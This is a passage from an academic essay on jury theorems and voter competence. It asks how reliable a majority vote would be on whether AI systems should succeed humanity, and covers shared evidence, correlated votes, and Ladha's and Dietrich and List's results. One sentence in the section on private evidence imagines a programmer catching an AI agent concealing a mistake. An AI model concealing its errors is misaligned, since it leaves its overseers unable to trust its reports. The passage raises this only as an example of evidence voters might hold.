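Questions that reach a ballot are not typical political questions, so even if people get most political questions right, they may not get these right. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, observe that we put an issue to a vote precisely because there is a good case on both sides. They add that surveys find voters badly informed about public affairs, although simple shortcuts may still guide them to sensible choices.

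We can't take voters' competence for granted on contested questions. Estlund (2008) points out in *Democratic Authority* that Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress systematically vote against each other on many issues. If they always did so, one party's competence would be 1 minus the other's, so at most one could exceed one half. With parties of equal size, average competence would be exactly one half, and it would be lower if the larger party were wrong more often. The same would apply to two camps that regularly opposed each other on questions about AI.

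Judgments about new technology are closer to the subject, and events eventually show whether some of them were right, such as the judgment that a new crop is safe to eat. Researchers can also measure the errors in recorded forecasts about AI. But these judgments are mostly about what a technology will do. Someone could have an excellent record on them and still be wrong about whether a conscious machine's happiness counts as much as a person's.

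Some past votes have been about whose interests or voice should count. In 1959, about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected women's right to vote in federal elections, and in 1971 about two thirds accepted it. If the correct answer was the same both times, one of these large majorities was wrong. These votes were about political rights, so they are only a rough guide to judgments about moral standing. Such judgments are also hard to score, because people today assess earlier generations by their own moral views, and by that standard their own judgments always count as correct.

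Irreversible choices are also hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Voters cannot try such a choice out first, so their evidence has to come from argument, analogy or small-scale tests. This may make misleading evidence more common, though it is hard to say by how much.

A vote on AI succession belongs to all four classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here, irreversible votes on whether to hand the future to a new kind of being, has no past members. Broader classes have more members, but they leave out features that could make this question unusually misleading.

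More data of the ordinary kind would not solve this. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions at once, and that purely statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently. But they say these tools cannot solve it for an individual probability. The probability that the evidence on AI succession is misleading is an individual probability.

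### Would people notice that they are usually wrong?

Dietrich's general argument against widespread incompetence is that it would be unstable. Once people notice that they are wrong more often than right, they can vote for whatever seems wrong to them, which would raise a competence of 0.4 to 0.6. The handbook chapter repeats this argument in reply to scholars who question voters' competence on empirical grounds.

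A person can reverse their judgment sincerely. Someone who has learned that their first impressions of strangers are usually wrong may honestly come to believe the opposite of a first impression. But learning this takes a lot of feedback. A person with a competence of 0.4 who answers 20 questions will still get at least half of them right about a quarter of the time, and may see no reason to change. With 100 questions, the same person will score below half about 97 percent of the time. The feedback must also come from questions of the right kind, since someone can be competent on political questions in general and incompetent on those about moral standing.

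A doctor who makes many diagnoses and later sees the test results gets this kind of feedback. Swiss men voting on women's suffrage in 1971 had some too, because they could look at neighbouring countries where women had voted for decades. Voters on AI succession would have no such comparison, because we know of no civilisation that has handed its future to AI systems.

The vote itself wouldn't provide feedback in time either. If "yes" won and was wrong, the mistake would become apparent only after humanity had given up its place. A "no" would allow another vote, but people still wouldn't see what succession would have been like. Voters could test themselves beforehand on smaller factual questions about AI, but this wouldn't test their moral judgments.

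Even with excellent feedback, the instability argument would show only that voters are competent on average. In the running example, voters' competence is 0.3 when the evidence is misleading and 0.7 when it isn't. Always reversing their judgments would swap these figures and lower their average from 0.62 to 0.38. Reversing helps only when the evidence is misleading, and voters can't tell when that is. They can therefore be incompetent on AI succession even if they have no reason to change their general habits.

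### What the votes can reveal about competence

Goodin and Estlund suggest estimating voters' competence from the result. If a large electorate of independent and equally competent voters divides 60 to 40, their competence must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4, and we have to decide which is more believable.

One possible guide is a "principle of charity", a presumption that fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong unless we have a special reason to think otherwise. A charitable person may find it unbelievable that voters are right only 30 percent of the time, but not that they are right 49.9 percent of the time, so a landslide is more persuasive than a narrow victory. Under Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, a majority of 51 percent in a huge electorate is practically as certain to be right as one of 70 percent. Goodin and Estlund leave open whether we should be charitable in any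 particular case.

Shared evidence weakens this argument for trusting landslides. Suppose the evidence about AI succession were so clear that each voter read it correctly with probability 0.95. About 95 percent would then vote for the side it favoured, and their competence would be 0.95 if that side was right and 0.05 if the evidence was misleading. Even voters with good judgment could therefore have a competence of 0.05, and in the running example the evidence has a 0.2 probability of being misleading, however clear it is. The two Swiss votes produced majorities of nearly the same size on opposite sides, so no one could have told from size alone which to believe.

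Goodin and Estlund warn that if all voters take their cues from the same misleading sources, they could do systematically worse than chance, in a "common mode failure". Their example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorised military action in Vietnam and which about 98 percent of the voting US senators supported. It is hard to believe that senators are right 98 percent of the time, or only 2 percent of the time, on any subject. Goodin and Estlund think it more plausible that the senators all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabrications.

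*A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Atkinson and Romeijn 2009, published in 2011 as *Learning juror competence*) makes the inference from votes to competence precise. Its theorem revises a result that List examines in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. That result assumes that all jurors have the same known competence *q*, whichever verdict is correct, and that guilt and innocence are equally probable before the vote. If the majority is ahead by *d* votes, the odds that it is right are (*q*/(1 − *q*)) to the power *d*, whatever the size of the jury. A 56 to 44 vote for guilt is therefore stronger evidence than a unanimous vote by ten jurors, since its margin is twelve votes instead of ten.

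Atkinson and Romeijn find this suspicious. By a standard statistical test, the unanimous vote fits a competence of at least 0.79, while the divided vote fits one of at most 0.61. If the two juries were equally competent, at least one of these results would be very unlikely. A more natural explanation is that the ten jurors found it easier to recognise the truth.

Atkinson and Romeijn therefore treat competence as unknown. Their *prior*, the probability distribution that describes what we believe before seeing the votes, makes guilt and innocence equally probable. Whichever is true, it also makes every competence between one half and 1 equally probable. The chance *r* of a juror voting "guilty" is above one half if the defendant is guilty and below one half if not, so *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After *a* votes for guilt and *b* for innocence, the probability density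 of *r* is proportional to *r*ᵃ(1 − *r*)ᵇ. The probability of guilt is the share of this distribution that lies above one half.

This reverses the ranking of the two juries. The probability of guilt is 0.9995 with the unanimous jury of ten, but only about 0.884 with the divided jury of 100. If the margin stays at twelve votes while the jury grows without limit, the probability that the majority is right falls towards one half. It rises towards 1 if the margin grows faster than the square root of the number of jurors, as it does when the majority keeps the same percentage of the votes. For a hundred million voters that square root is 10,000, so even a majority of 50.1 percent, with a margin of 200,000 votes, would be practically certain to be right.

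But this near-certainty depends on the prior, which excludes any competence below one half. We can then learn from the votes how far the voters' competence exceeds one half, but not whether it does. Suppose we instead give probability 0.8 to competences above one half and 0.2 to their mirror images below it. Even a clear majority among a hundred million voters is then right with probability 0.8, the probability we gave to competence above one half before the vote. If we had given equal probability to both halves, the vote would have left us exactly as uncertain about AI succession as before.

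Atkinson and Romeijn also assume that jurors are independent given their competence and the correct verdict. Voters with shared evidence meet this assumption if competence means competence on this one problem, because the values 0.7 and 0.3 already include the effect of the evidence. But the prior must then allow for a competence of 0.3. If competence means an average over a class of problems, excluding values below one half is easier to defend, but shared evidence makes the votes correlated. The conflict that Dietrich found between Condorcet's premises therefore remains when competence is unknown.

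Atkinson and Romeijn themselves say that relaxing independence is important for applying such theorems in practice. They worry that a small jury may be unanimous because of groupthink, and suggest correcting for this with a prior concentrated around *r* = ½. That prior would make a difference for ten jurors, but a hundred million votes would normally overwhelm it.

### How the wording of the options affects competence

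Since nobody can measure competence on AI succession, a supporter of the vote might assume that people do slightly better than a coin toss. Estlund's *disjunction problem* shows that this assumption may be stronger than it sounds, because how well a random guess does depends on how we divide up the options.

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. Someone slightly better than random might choose A with probability 0.34. Estlund notes that if the ballot instead offers A against "B or C", the same person must choose A with a probability above 0.5 to be better than random, although they have learned nothing new.

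Estlund also uses the story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. If someone asks them whether the animal is an elephant, "no" covers hippos, rhinos, mules, horses and every other animal. With so little information, a thoughtful person may well say "no" and be wrong, whereas a coin would be right half the time. Political options often cover many possibilities too. A decision to build a bridge, for example, leaves open how many lanes it will have and when construction will start.

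In the handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the objection is overstated, because a difference in how specific the two options are does harm only when it is large. For example, someone who has just eaten exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast would still find that very specific truth improbable. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes a panel that must judge whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The panel may well reject this when it is true, because the evidence also fits slightly different figures. Even then, its competence falls below one half only in cases where the specific answer is correct. Its average competence stays high, because those cases are rare.

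High average competence is less reassuring for a single vote. Suppose a ballot proposes that a particular AI system take over on a particular date. Such a proposal has a 2 percent chance of being right. Each voter votes "yes" on a right proposal with probability 0.2 and "no" on a wrong one with probability 0.98, so average competence is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. Yet if the electorate is large, the majority will almost certainly vote "no" whether the proposal is right or wrong, so the result gives almost no information. Someone who knew these figures could learn more from the share of "yes" votes, which would be about 20 percent if the proposal were right and 2 percent if it were wrong.

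The wording can also disadvantage the other side. Suppose the ballot asked whether *any* AI succession, at any time, would be better than permanent human control. "No" would then be correct only if every possible succession were worse. Voters might find such a sweeping claim hard to believe even if it were true.

The broader question, whether it would be better for AI systems to replace humanity, avoids both extremes. But voters may not know which systems would take over. They might reasonably judge by the whole range of possible successors and vote "no" because most seem bad. If the actual successors were among the good ones, these voters would be wrong for much the same reason as the blind men, even if they had interpreted all their evidence correctly.

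## How reliable is a majority when every voter has the same evidence?

A voter who interprets the evidence on AI succession perfectly can still vote for the wrong answer if the evidence is misleading. Condorcet's definition of competence doesn't distinguish this voter from one who misreads good evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, *Synthese*, 2004) treats the two failures separately and redefines competence so that voters can be both competent and independent even when the evidence is misleading. Under this definition, Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough majority is almost certainly right no longer holds.

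### From the state to the evidence to the votes

If each juror viewed the crime scene from a different position and found a separate item of evidence, every additional juror would bring new information, and a large enough jury could approach certainty by combining it. When all jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, an extra juror adds only another opinion about the same evidence. Dietrich and List think that most real juries, and many committees and expert panels, resemble this second kind of jury. Courts even require jurors to rely on shared evidence, since they must ignore anything they learn outside the courtroom.

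The difference shows up in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For Condorcet's theorem, an arrow runs from the state directly to each vote. When jurors share their evidence, the arrows instead form a chain:

> state → shared evidence → votes

By Reichenbach's principle, the votes are independent of one another given the evidence. The chain also implies that, given the evidence, the state has no further effect on how people vote. For example, if a guilty defendant and an innocent one had the same fingerprints, weak alibi and nervous smile, each juror would be equally likely to convict either.

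Dietrich and List show that their results still hold if the first arrow is reversed, so that the evidence causes the state, or if something else causes both, as long as the state is connected to the votes only through the evidence. This matters for AI succession because part of the state lies in the future. What would become of the humans still alive cannot have caused the evidence that voters see today. Dietrich and List give a similar example, in which a suspect bought a gun two days before the crime. The purchase is evidence of guilt, but the crime did not cause it. In AI succession, the goals that companies build into AI systems could be such a common cause, since they affect both how the systems behave now and what the systems would do with the future.

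Dietrich and List then redefine competence. They assume that every possible body of evidence has an *ideal* interpretation, which is the vote of an imaginary observer who does not know the truth but makes the best possible use of the evidence. The ideal vote differs from the correct vote when the evidence is misleading, for instance because the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. A voter's competence is now the probability of matching the ideal vote, given the evidence. We can call this *interpretive competence* to distinguish it from the probability of being right. It must exceed one half for every possible body of evidence, but it can vary with the evidence. Dietrich and List suggest it might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

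In the running example, interpretive competence is 0.7 whether or not the shared evidence is misleading. Holding the evidence fixed therefore makes the votes independent and leaves the voters competent in the new sense. Voters do not need to know all the evidence. A juror can miss the defendant's smile and still be competent, if the juror is still more likely than not to vote the way someone who had noticed everything would.

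It is less clear what makes an interpretation ideal. Dietrich and List suggest that the ideal observer starts from a prior probability of guilt that is either objective or shared by the group, updates it on the evidence, and votes "guilty" if the result exceeds some threshold. On AI succession, people could disagree about both the prior and the threshold. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 percent probable that succession would be better. An observer with a threshold of 50 percent would vote "yes", while one who demands 95 percent before an irreversible step would vote "no". Voters who disagree about whether humanity has innate value may not share a prior, and then no single vote is ideal for the whole electorate, although the running example assumes that there is one.

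### What a growing majority converges on

Dietrich and List prove in their main theorem that, as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, and the probability that the majority is *correct* approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The probability that the evidence is not misleading may differ depending on whether "yes" or "no" is correct, and the theorem covers both cases.

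The proof first holds one body of evidence fixed. Given that evidence, the votes are independent, and each matches the ideal observer's vote with the same probability above one half. By the law of large numbers, the share of matching votes approaches that probability as the electorate grows, so matching votes almost certainly form a majority in a large electorate. This is true of every possible body of evidence. Dietrich and List then average the probability of a matching majority over all of them, weighting each body of evidence by how probable it is in the actual state. Since each of the averaged probabilities approaches 1, so does the average. (When there are infinitely many possible bodies of evidence, this step needs a theorem about exchanging limits and averages.) The majority of a very large electorate therefore almost certainly votes as the ideal observer would, and is right when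 that observer is right.

The clearer the evidence, the fewer voters it takes for the majority to match the ideal vote reliably. With an interpretive competence of 0.95, three voters are enough for the two to match with probability 0.99, but with 0.55 it takes more than 500.

If *M* is the probability that most voters read the evidence correctly, the majority in the running example is right with probability 0.8 × *M* + 0.2 × (1 − *M*). As the electorate grows, *M* approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches 0.8. The table compares these voters with independent voters who are individually just as likely to be right:

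| Number of voters | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent voters with competence 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.796 |
| 101 | 0.79999 | 0.993 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 1 |

With three voters, the shared evidence hardly affects the majority's reliability. With 101 voters, adding a hundred million more would raise that reliability by less than 0.00001.

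In a large vote, independent voters with a competence of 0.62 would give the correct answer about 62 percent of the vote every time. With shared evidence, the correct answer would get either about 70 or about 30 percent, and almost never close to 62.

Voting still helps these voters because it cancels individual misreadings, which raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.62 to 0.8. This is useful if nobody can identify the best interpreters in advance. But a single observer who read the evidence perfectly would also be right with probability 0.8. Improving how reliably people read the evidence from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise each voter's competence to 0.74 but leave the majority's limit at 0.8. Raising the reliability of the evidence itself from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise that limit to 0.9. For a national electorate, then, better research on AI would improve the result more than better-trained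 voters would, as long as voters are already more likely than not to read the evidence correctly.

Earlier work on dependent voters studied opinion leaders and dominant schools of thought. Dietrich and List point out that those models mostly kept Condorcet's limit of 1 if the correlation was not too strong, and implied only that larger groups were needed to get close to it. With shared evidence, the limit itself is lower.

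### Common causes that are not evidence

Voters may also have seen the same frightening film about AI, which is a common cause of their votes but not evidence. Their votes would then be correlated even with the evidence held fixed, because one voter's misreading of the evidence would be a sign that the film had frightened the others too.

Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) offer a version of the theorem for this case, the *Best Responder Corollary*, in the chapter *Independence Revisited* of *An epistemic theory of democracy*. The best responder is an imaginary person who faces the same situation as the voters and responds to it as well as possible. Suppose that the votes are independent given the situation, and that each voter is more likely than not to vote as the best responder would. Then, as the electorate grows, the majority becomes almost sure to vote as the best responder would, and its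 probability of being right converges to the best responder's.

The reasoning is the same as for shared evidence, except that the whole situation replaces the evidence. But voters must now be more likely than not to give the best response even in situations that contain the film.

Suppose that in the running example, one situation in ten contains such a scare, whether or not the evidence is misleading, and that frightened voters read the evidence correctly with probability only 0.4. In those situations, the majority of a large group goes against the evidence. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas the best responder, who reads the evidence correctly despite the film, is right with probability 0.8. The majority therefore can't be more reliable than the evidence unless voters happen to misread it mainly when it is misleading.

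### How confident an observer can become

An observer who sees "yes" win wants to know how likely "yes" is to be correct. That probability depends on the observer's prior as well as on how often a majority is right.

Let *r* be the observer's prior probability for "yes". Let *h* be the probability that the evidence points to "yes" when "yes" is correct, and *f* the probability that it points to "yes" when "no" is correct. Dietrich and List prove a result that amounts to this: after a unanimous "yes" from an electorate that grows without limit, the observer's confidence in "yes" approaches

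> *r* × *h* / (*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

The observer would be exactly this confident after learning that the ideal interpretation of the evidence is "yes". Under Condorcet's assumptions, the observer's confidence would approach 1 instead.

In the running example, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. An observer who starts at 0.5 can reach at most 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. An observer who starts at 0.1 can reach at most 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. This sceptic has become three times as confident in "yes" but should still think "no" more likely, even if every human being voted "yes". (An ideal observer who also started at 0.1 would not have voted "yes" on such evidence. The figure of 0.31 applies to an outsider who is more sceptical than the ideal observer whose judgment the voters approximate.)

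The ceiling on the observer's confidence is the same whether or not the vote is unanimous. Dietrich and List note that a very large jury would practically never be unanimous unless its members interpreted the evidence perfectly, and they show that the ceiling doesn't change if the majority's share settles at the voters' interpretive competence, here 70 percent. A small lead is enough to bring the confidence close to the ceiling. If the observer starts at 0.5, a lead of ten votes raises it to 0.7999. The same lead among independent voters with a competence of 0.7 would raise it to 0.9998.

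Criminal courts convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, which Dietrich and List illustrate with a probability of 0.95. If the ceiling is no higher than that, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction. Someone might reasonably demand the same standard before an irreversible handover to AI systems. Assume again that the evidence is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. For an observer who starts at 0.5, the ceiling equals the reliability of the evidence, which must therefore exceed 0.95. An observer who starts at 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9 and needs odds above 19 to 1. The evidence must then be more than 171 times as likely to point to "yes" when "yes" is correct as when "no" is correct, which requires a reliability above 171/172, or about 0.994.

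This second observer would accept a "no" majority on weaker evidence than a "yes" majority. The observer starts at 0.9 for "no", so evidence that is right only 80 percent of the time would raise that to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the voters and the evidence, and one of them could, without contradiction, accept a "no" from an electorate whose "yes" would not have persuaded them.

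The formula also shows that, for someone who wants proof of "yes", the errors that matter most are cases where the evidence points to "yes" but "no" is correct. Suppose the ideal observer and the voters demanded stronger evidence before voting "yes". The evidence might then point to "yes" in only half of the cases where "yes" is correct, but in 1 percent of the cases where "no" is correct. For an observer who starts at 0.5, a "yes" majority would now justify a confidence of 0.98 in "yes". A "no" majority would justify a confidence of only about 0.66 in "no", because many good successions would fail to meet the stricter standard. Whether the stricter standard is acceptable depends on how much worse it would be to accept a disastrous succession than to refuse a good one.

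### Evidence that cannot settle the question

Evidence can favour the wrong answer or favour neither. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, many decision problems may be *underdetermined*, meaning that all the influences on the population, including all the evidence, together fail to determine which answer is correct. Criminal trials are normally underdetermined. A vote among mathematicians on a conjecture is an exception, because logical facts settle the matter even if the mathematicians don't see how. The entry also mentions a more lasting kind of underdetermination, discussed by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in which even future evidence never reveals the truth with certainty.

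Whether AI systems could be conscious may be a question of this lasting kind. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues use the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and they look in AI systems for features that neuroscientific theories associate with it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may instead depend on being alive. If so, a machine could perform all the relevant computations and feel nothing. It is hard to decide between these views by studying people and animals, because they are all alive and all perform computations. Asking an AI system doesn't help much either, because a system trained on human writing can learn to describe feelings whether or not it has any. The philosopher Tom McClelland, also writing in 2025, recommends agnosticism and thinks we may never be able to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

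Suppose that McClelland is right and that the correct answer on the ballot depends on whether the successors would be conscious. The available evidence would then be about equally probable whichever answer is correct, so *h* and *f* would be equal. They would cancel out of the formula, and the observer's confidence would stay at *r* after the vote, however many voters there were.

Even when the shared evidence is inconclusive, the vote could produce a landslide. The model has no abstentions, so the ideal observer must vote "yes" or "no", perhaps by following a convention of voting "no" when the evidence is inconclusive. If each voter follows that convention with probability 0.95, about 95 percent will vote "no". Someone who saw only the result might think the evidence against AI succession was overwhelming.

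In a less extreme case, suppose the evidence reveals the correct answer with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uninformative, and that voters choose "no" by default. A large majority for "yes" would then be conclusive, because it could occur only if the evidence had revealed that "yes" was correct. A large majority for "no" could reflect either evidence against succession or a lack of evidence, so it would raise an observer's confidence that "no" is correct from 0.5 to only 1/1.6 = 0.625. To interpret the result, the observer would need to know how people vote when the evidence is uninformative.

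Voters may be able to answer the ballot question even if they are uncertain about consciousness. If there were clear evidence that the likely successors would destroy everything anyone values, "no" might be correct even if those successors were conscious. Someone who thinks humanity has innate value may also reject succession regardless of what machines can feel. Uncertainty about consciousness is most serious for views such as Faggella's, where the case for stepping aside depends on the successors having experiences worth having.

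### What if voters also have evidence of their own?

Voters learn some things from their own experience rather than from public sources. A programmer may have caught an AI agent concealing a mistake. A teacher may have watched pupils become more or less capable as they relied on AI. Someone who has cared for a parent with dementia may have learned something about how much the value of a life depends on rational abilities, which bears on the moral part of the question. If such evidence differs from voter to voter, adding voters adds information, as it does when jurors examine the crime scene from different positions.

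Private evidence can raise the limit above 0.8, but only if enough voters rely on it. Suppose a share *s* of the voters in the running example ignore the shared evidence and vote on private evidence, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others given the state. When the shared evidence is misleading, the expected share of correct votes is 0.6 × *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*), or 0.3 + 0.3*s*, which exceeds one half only if *s* is greater than two thirds. Below that level, the majority of a very large electorate is still wrong whenever the shared evidence is misleading, so the limit remains 0.8; above it, the limit jumps to 1. If private evidence made these voters right with probability 0.9, *s* would have to exceed only one third.

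Even a smaller group of voters with private evidence could make correct majorities differ in size from wrong ones. If 40 percent of the electorate relied on private evidence with a competence of 0.6, the winning side would get about 66 percent of the vote when the shared evidence was good and about 58 percent when it was misleading. An observer who knew all these figures could tell a correct majority from a wrong one, and should conclude from a 58 percent vote for "yes" that "no" is correct. But this inference depends on knowing the figures precisely. If the observer knows only that the other voters read the shared evidence correctly with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, correct majorities could range from 60 to 72 percent and wrong ones from 52 to 64 percent, so a 62 percent majority could be either correct or wrong.

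All this assumes that private evidence is independent given the state, which *Jury Theorems* describes as implausible in most cases. Its example is doctors who each test the same patient for a virus. Their tests seem separate, but something about the patient's body might make all of them unreliable. Similarly, each voter has a different conversation with an AI system, but if training makes all the systems describe feelings convincingly, millions of people may come away with the same false impression. If everyone based their vote on such conversations, and these misled most people with probability 0.15, the limit of the majority's reliability would be 0.85 however many conversations took place.

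Voters can also tell each other what they know. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three failures of majority voting that successful discussion reduces. Majorities give too much weight to widespread evidence, ignore the fact that some voters have better evidence than others, and overlook evidence that is informative only in combination. The programmer who caught an AI agent concealing a mistake has only one vote, however important the discovery, whereas a newspaper story can influence millions. If the programmer publishes what happened, everyone can take it into account. But the discovery then becomes part of the shared evidence, and it raises the limit only if it makes that evidence less likely to mislead. Dietrich and Spiekermann also find four systematic exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less competent.

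## How much correlation between votes can the jury theorem tolerate?

Real voters share only part of what they know, so a supporter of a vote on AI succession may hope that their errors are too weakly correlated to matter. Krishna Ladha studied the effect of correlated votes in three papers (1992, 1993 and 1995), and later authors worked out when the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Most of these results depend on *c*, the average correlation between pairs of votes.

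### Why shared errors do not average out

If a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, the vote of a voter with competence *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The *covariance* of two votes is the probability that both are right minus the product of their separate probabilities of being right. The correlation is the covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In the running example, the covariance is 0.0256, which is also the variance of competence across decision problems. Dividing by 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 gives a correlation of about 0.11.

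The variance of the *share* of correct votes combines the variances of all *n* votes with the covariances of all pairs. If every voter has the same competence, it equals

> *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *c*)

For independent voters, *c* is 0 and only the term with 1/*n* remains. It shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, which is why mistakes cancel in Condorcet's theorem. For correlated voters, the variance approaches *p*(1 − *p*)*c* instead. A large electorate contains far more pairs of voters than voters, so even tiny covariances between votes eventually add more to the variance than the individual votes' own variances do.

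In the running example, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches 0.0256 as more people vote, so its standard deviation stays near 16 percentage points around an average of 62 percent. The variation remains because the share is close to 70 percent when the evidence is good and close to 30 percent when it is misleading.

### Ladha's bound on correlation

Ladha's 1992 paper turns this variance into a guarantee. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the theorem. Let *d* be the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes. If *d* is positive, the majority is right with probability at least

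> *d*² / (σ² + *d*²)

Voters may differ in competence, as long as their average competence exceeds one half. The theorem also applies without information about groups of three or more voters, since σ² depends only on individual votes and pairs of votes.

The guarantee follows from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. A quantity with variance *v* falls *k* or more below its mean with probability at most *v*/(*v* + *k*²), whatever its distribution. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls at least *d* below its mean, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most σ²/(σ² + *d*²).

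Now suppose that everyone has competence *p* and the electorate is very large. Dividing by *n*² turns *d* into *p* − ½ and σ² into *p*(1 − *p*)*c*. The guaranteed probability becomes (*p* − ½)² / ((*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)*c*). Setting this to at least *p* and simplifying shows that the majority is at least as reliable as a single voter if

> *c* ≤ (*p* − ½)² / *p*²

| Competence | Highest correlation the condition allows | Standard deviation of the correct share at that correlation |
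|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.60 | 0.028 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.62 | 0.037 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.70 | 0.082 | 13 percentage points |

The last column expresses the correlations as variation in the share of correct votes when the same electorate answers many comparable questions. With a competence of 0.51, the condition fails if that share typically varies by more than about one percentage point from question to question. Hardly any real electorate could be that steady. Ladha's theorem is therefore almost no help for voters who are only slightly better than a coin toss, the case Condorcet's theorem is most famous for.

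In the running example, the correlation of 0.11 is almost three times the bound of 0.037. Ladha's formula guarantees only that the majority of a very large electorate is right with probability at least 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.36, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet the majority is actually right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.62 for one voter. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. As Arrhenius and Markström explain, a guarantee based only on pairwise correlations can be far below the true probability. It has to hold for every electorate with the same pairwise correlations, including the worst one.

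Small groups show this even without correlation. For *n* voters the condition becomes *c* ≤ (*nB* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *B* is the bound for a very large electorate. If competence is 0.62, the right-hand side is negative for fewer than 27 voters. Three independent voters (*c* = 0) therefore fail the condition, even though their majority is right with probability 0.677, compared with 0.62 for each voter alone.

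### Free speech and rival schools of thought

Because the bound applies to an average, some voters can be strongly correlated if others are not. Ladha concluded from this in the 1992 paper that where people can speak freely, different schools of thought can form, and their members need not all make the same mistake at the same time. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, calls this a strong argument for press freedom. According to Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha also showed that negative dependence across groups can make the majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed.

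Suppose voters on AI succession divide equally among three schools. One might draw mainly on AI research, another on philosophy and another on religious tradition. Each school has a body of evidence that points the right way with probability 0.8, and its members read that evidence correctly with probability 0.7. Every voter's competence is 0.62, as before, but the reliability of a very large majority depends on how the schools' evidence is related:

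| Evidence of the three schools | Average correlation | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all three | 0.109 | 0.8 |
| Misleading independently of one another | 0.036 | 0.896 |
| Never misleading for two schools at once | 0.018 | 1 |

If the evidence misleads only one school, the other two outvote it, and about 57 percent of all votes are correct. If the schools' evidence is independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two schools have misleading evidence, which has probability 0.104. The average correlation in this case is just below Ladha's bound. A government that silenced two schools and won their members over to the third would return the electorate to the first row, even if the third school's evidence were as good as the others'.

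Rival schools can cancel each other's errors, but disagreement alone is not enough to make the majority reliable. Two equal schools that always voted against each other would have an average competence of exactly one half, like the opposed parties in Estlund's example of the US Congress. Pivato warns that correlation within each faction may do more harm than opposition between factions does good. Rival schools also cannot make the votes of a whole nation strongly negatively correlated. Because variance is never negative, the average correlation *c* among *n* equally competent voters cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1), which is practically zero in a national electorate.

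### Interchangeable voters

In the 1993 paper, Ladha replaced the limit on correlation with a symmetry assumption. Voters are *interchangeable* if swapping some of them for others changes no probabilities, so the chance that three particular voters are right and two others are wrong is the same whichever five people we pick. Dietrich's planner who cannot tell the voters apart assigns probabilities this way.

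If the sequence of such voters could go on forever, Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that the votes behave as if a number *q* between 0 and 1 were first drawn at random from some probability distribution, and each voter were then independently right with probability *q*. The probability that *k* particular voters are right and *m* others are wrong is the average of *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ᵐ over that distribution.

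Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, interpret the drawn number as the public information about a case, including all the evidence and witnesses. In the running example, *q* is 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2. The same structure follows from Reichenbach's principle, which starts from causes, and from de Finetti's theorem, which assumes only symmetry. A planner can therefore use de Finetti's theorem without knowing what the voters have in common.

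According to Braha and de Aguiar, Ladha showed that the majority in a group of interchangeable voters does better than a single voter under broad conditions, but that its advantage declines as the correlation between votes increases. The conditions are needed because the majority in a very large group of interchangeable voters can also do worse than one voter, as in the earlier electorate that was highly competent on easy problems and slightly incompetent on the more numerous hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised Ladha's result.

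Peleg and Zamir point out that Ladha did not examine what happens as the number of interchangeable voters grows without limit. They show that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 if and only if *q* is above one half with probability 1. Correlation is therefore harmless in the long run if bad evidence still leaves voters' competence above one half, but any positive probability of circumstances that lower it to one half or less keeps the limit below 1. In those cases, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that *q* is below one half. That is 0.2 in the running example, the same error rate that Dietrich and List's theorem implies.

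Peleg and Zamir also derive a condition that the correlation must meet. If *q* never falls below one half and averages *p*, its variance can be at most (*p* − ½)(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) shows that a majority can become infallible only if

> *c* ≤ (*p* − ½) / *p*

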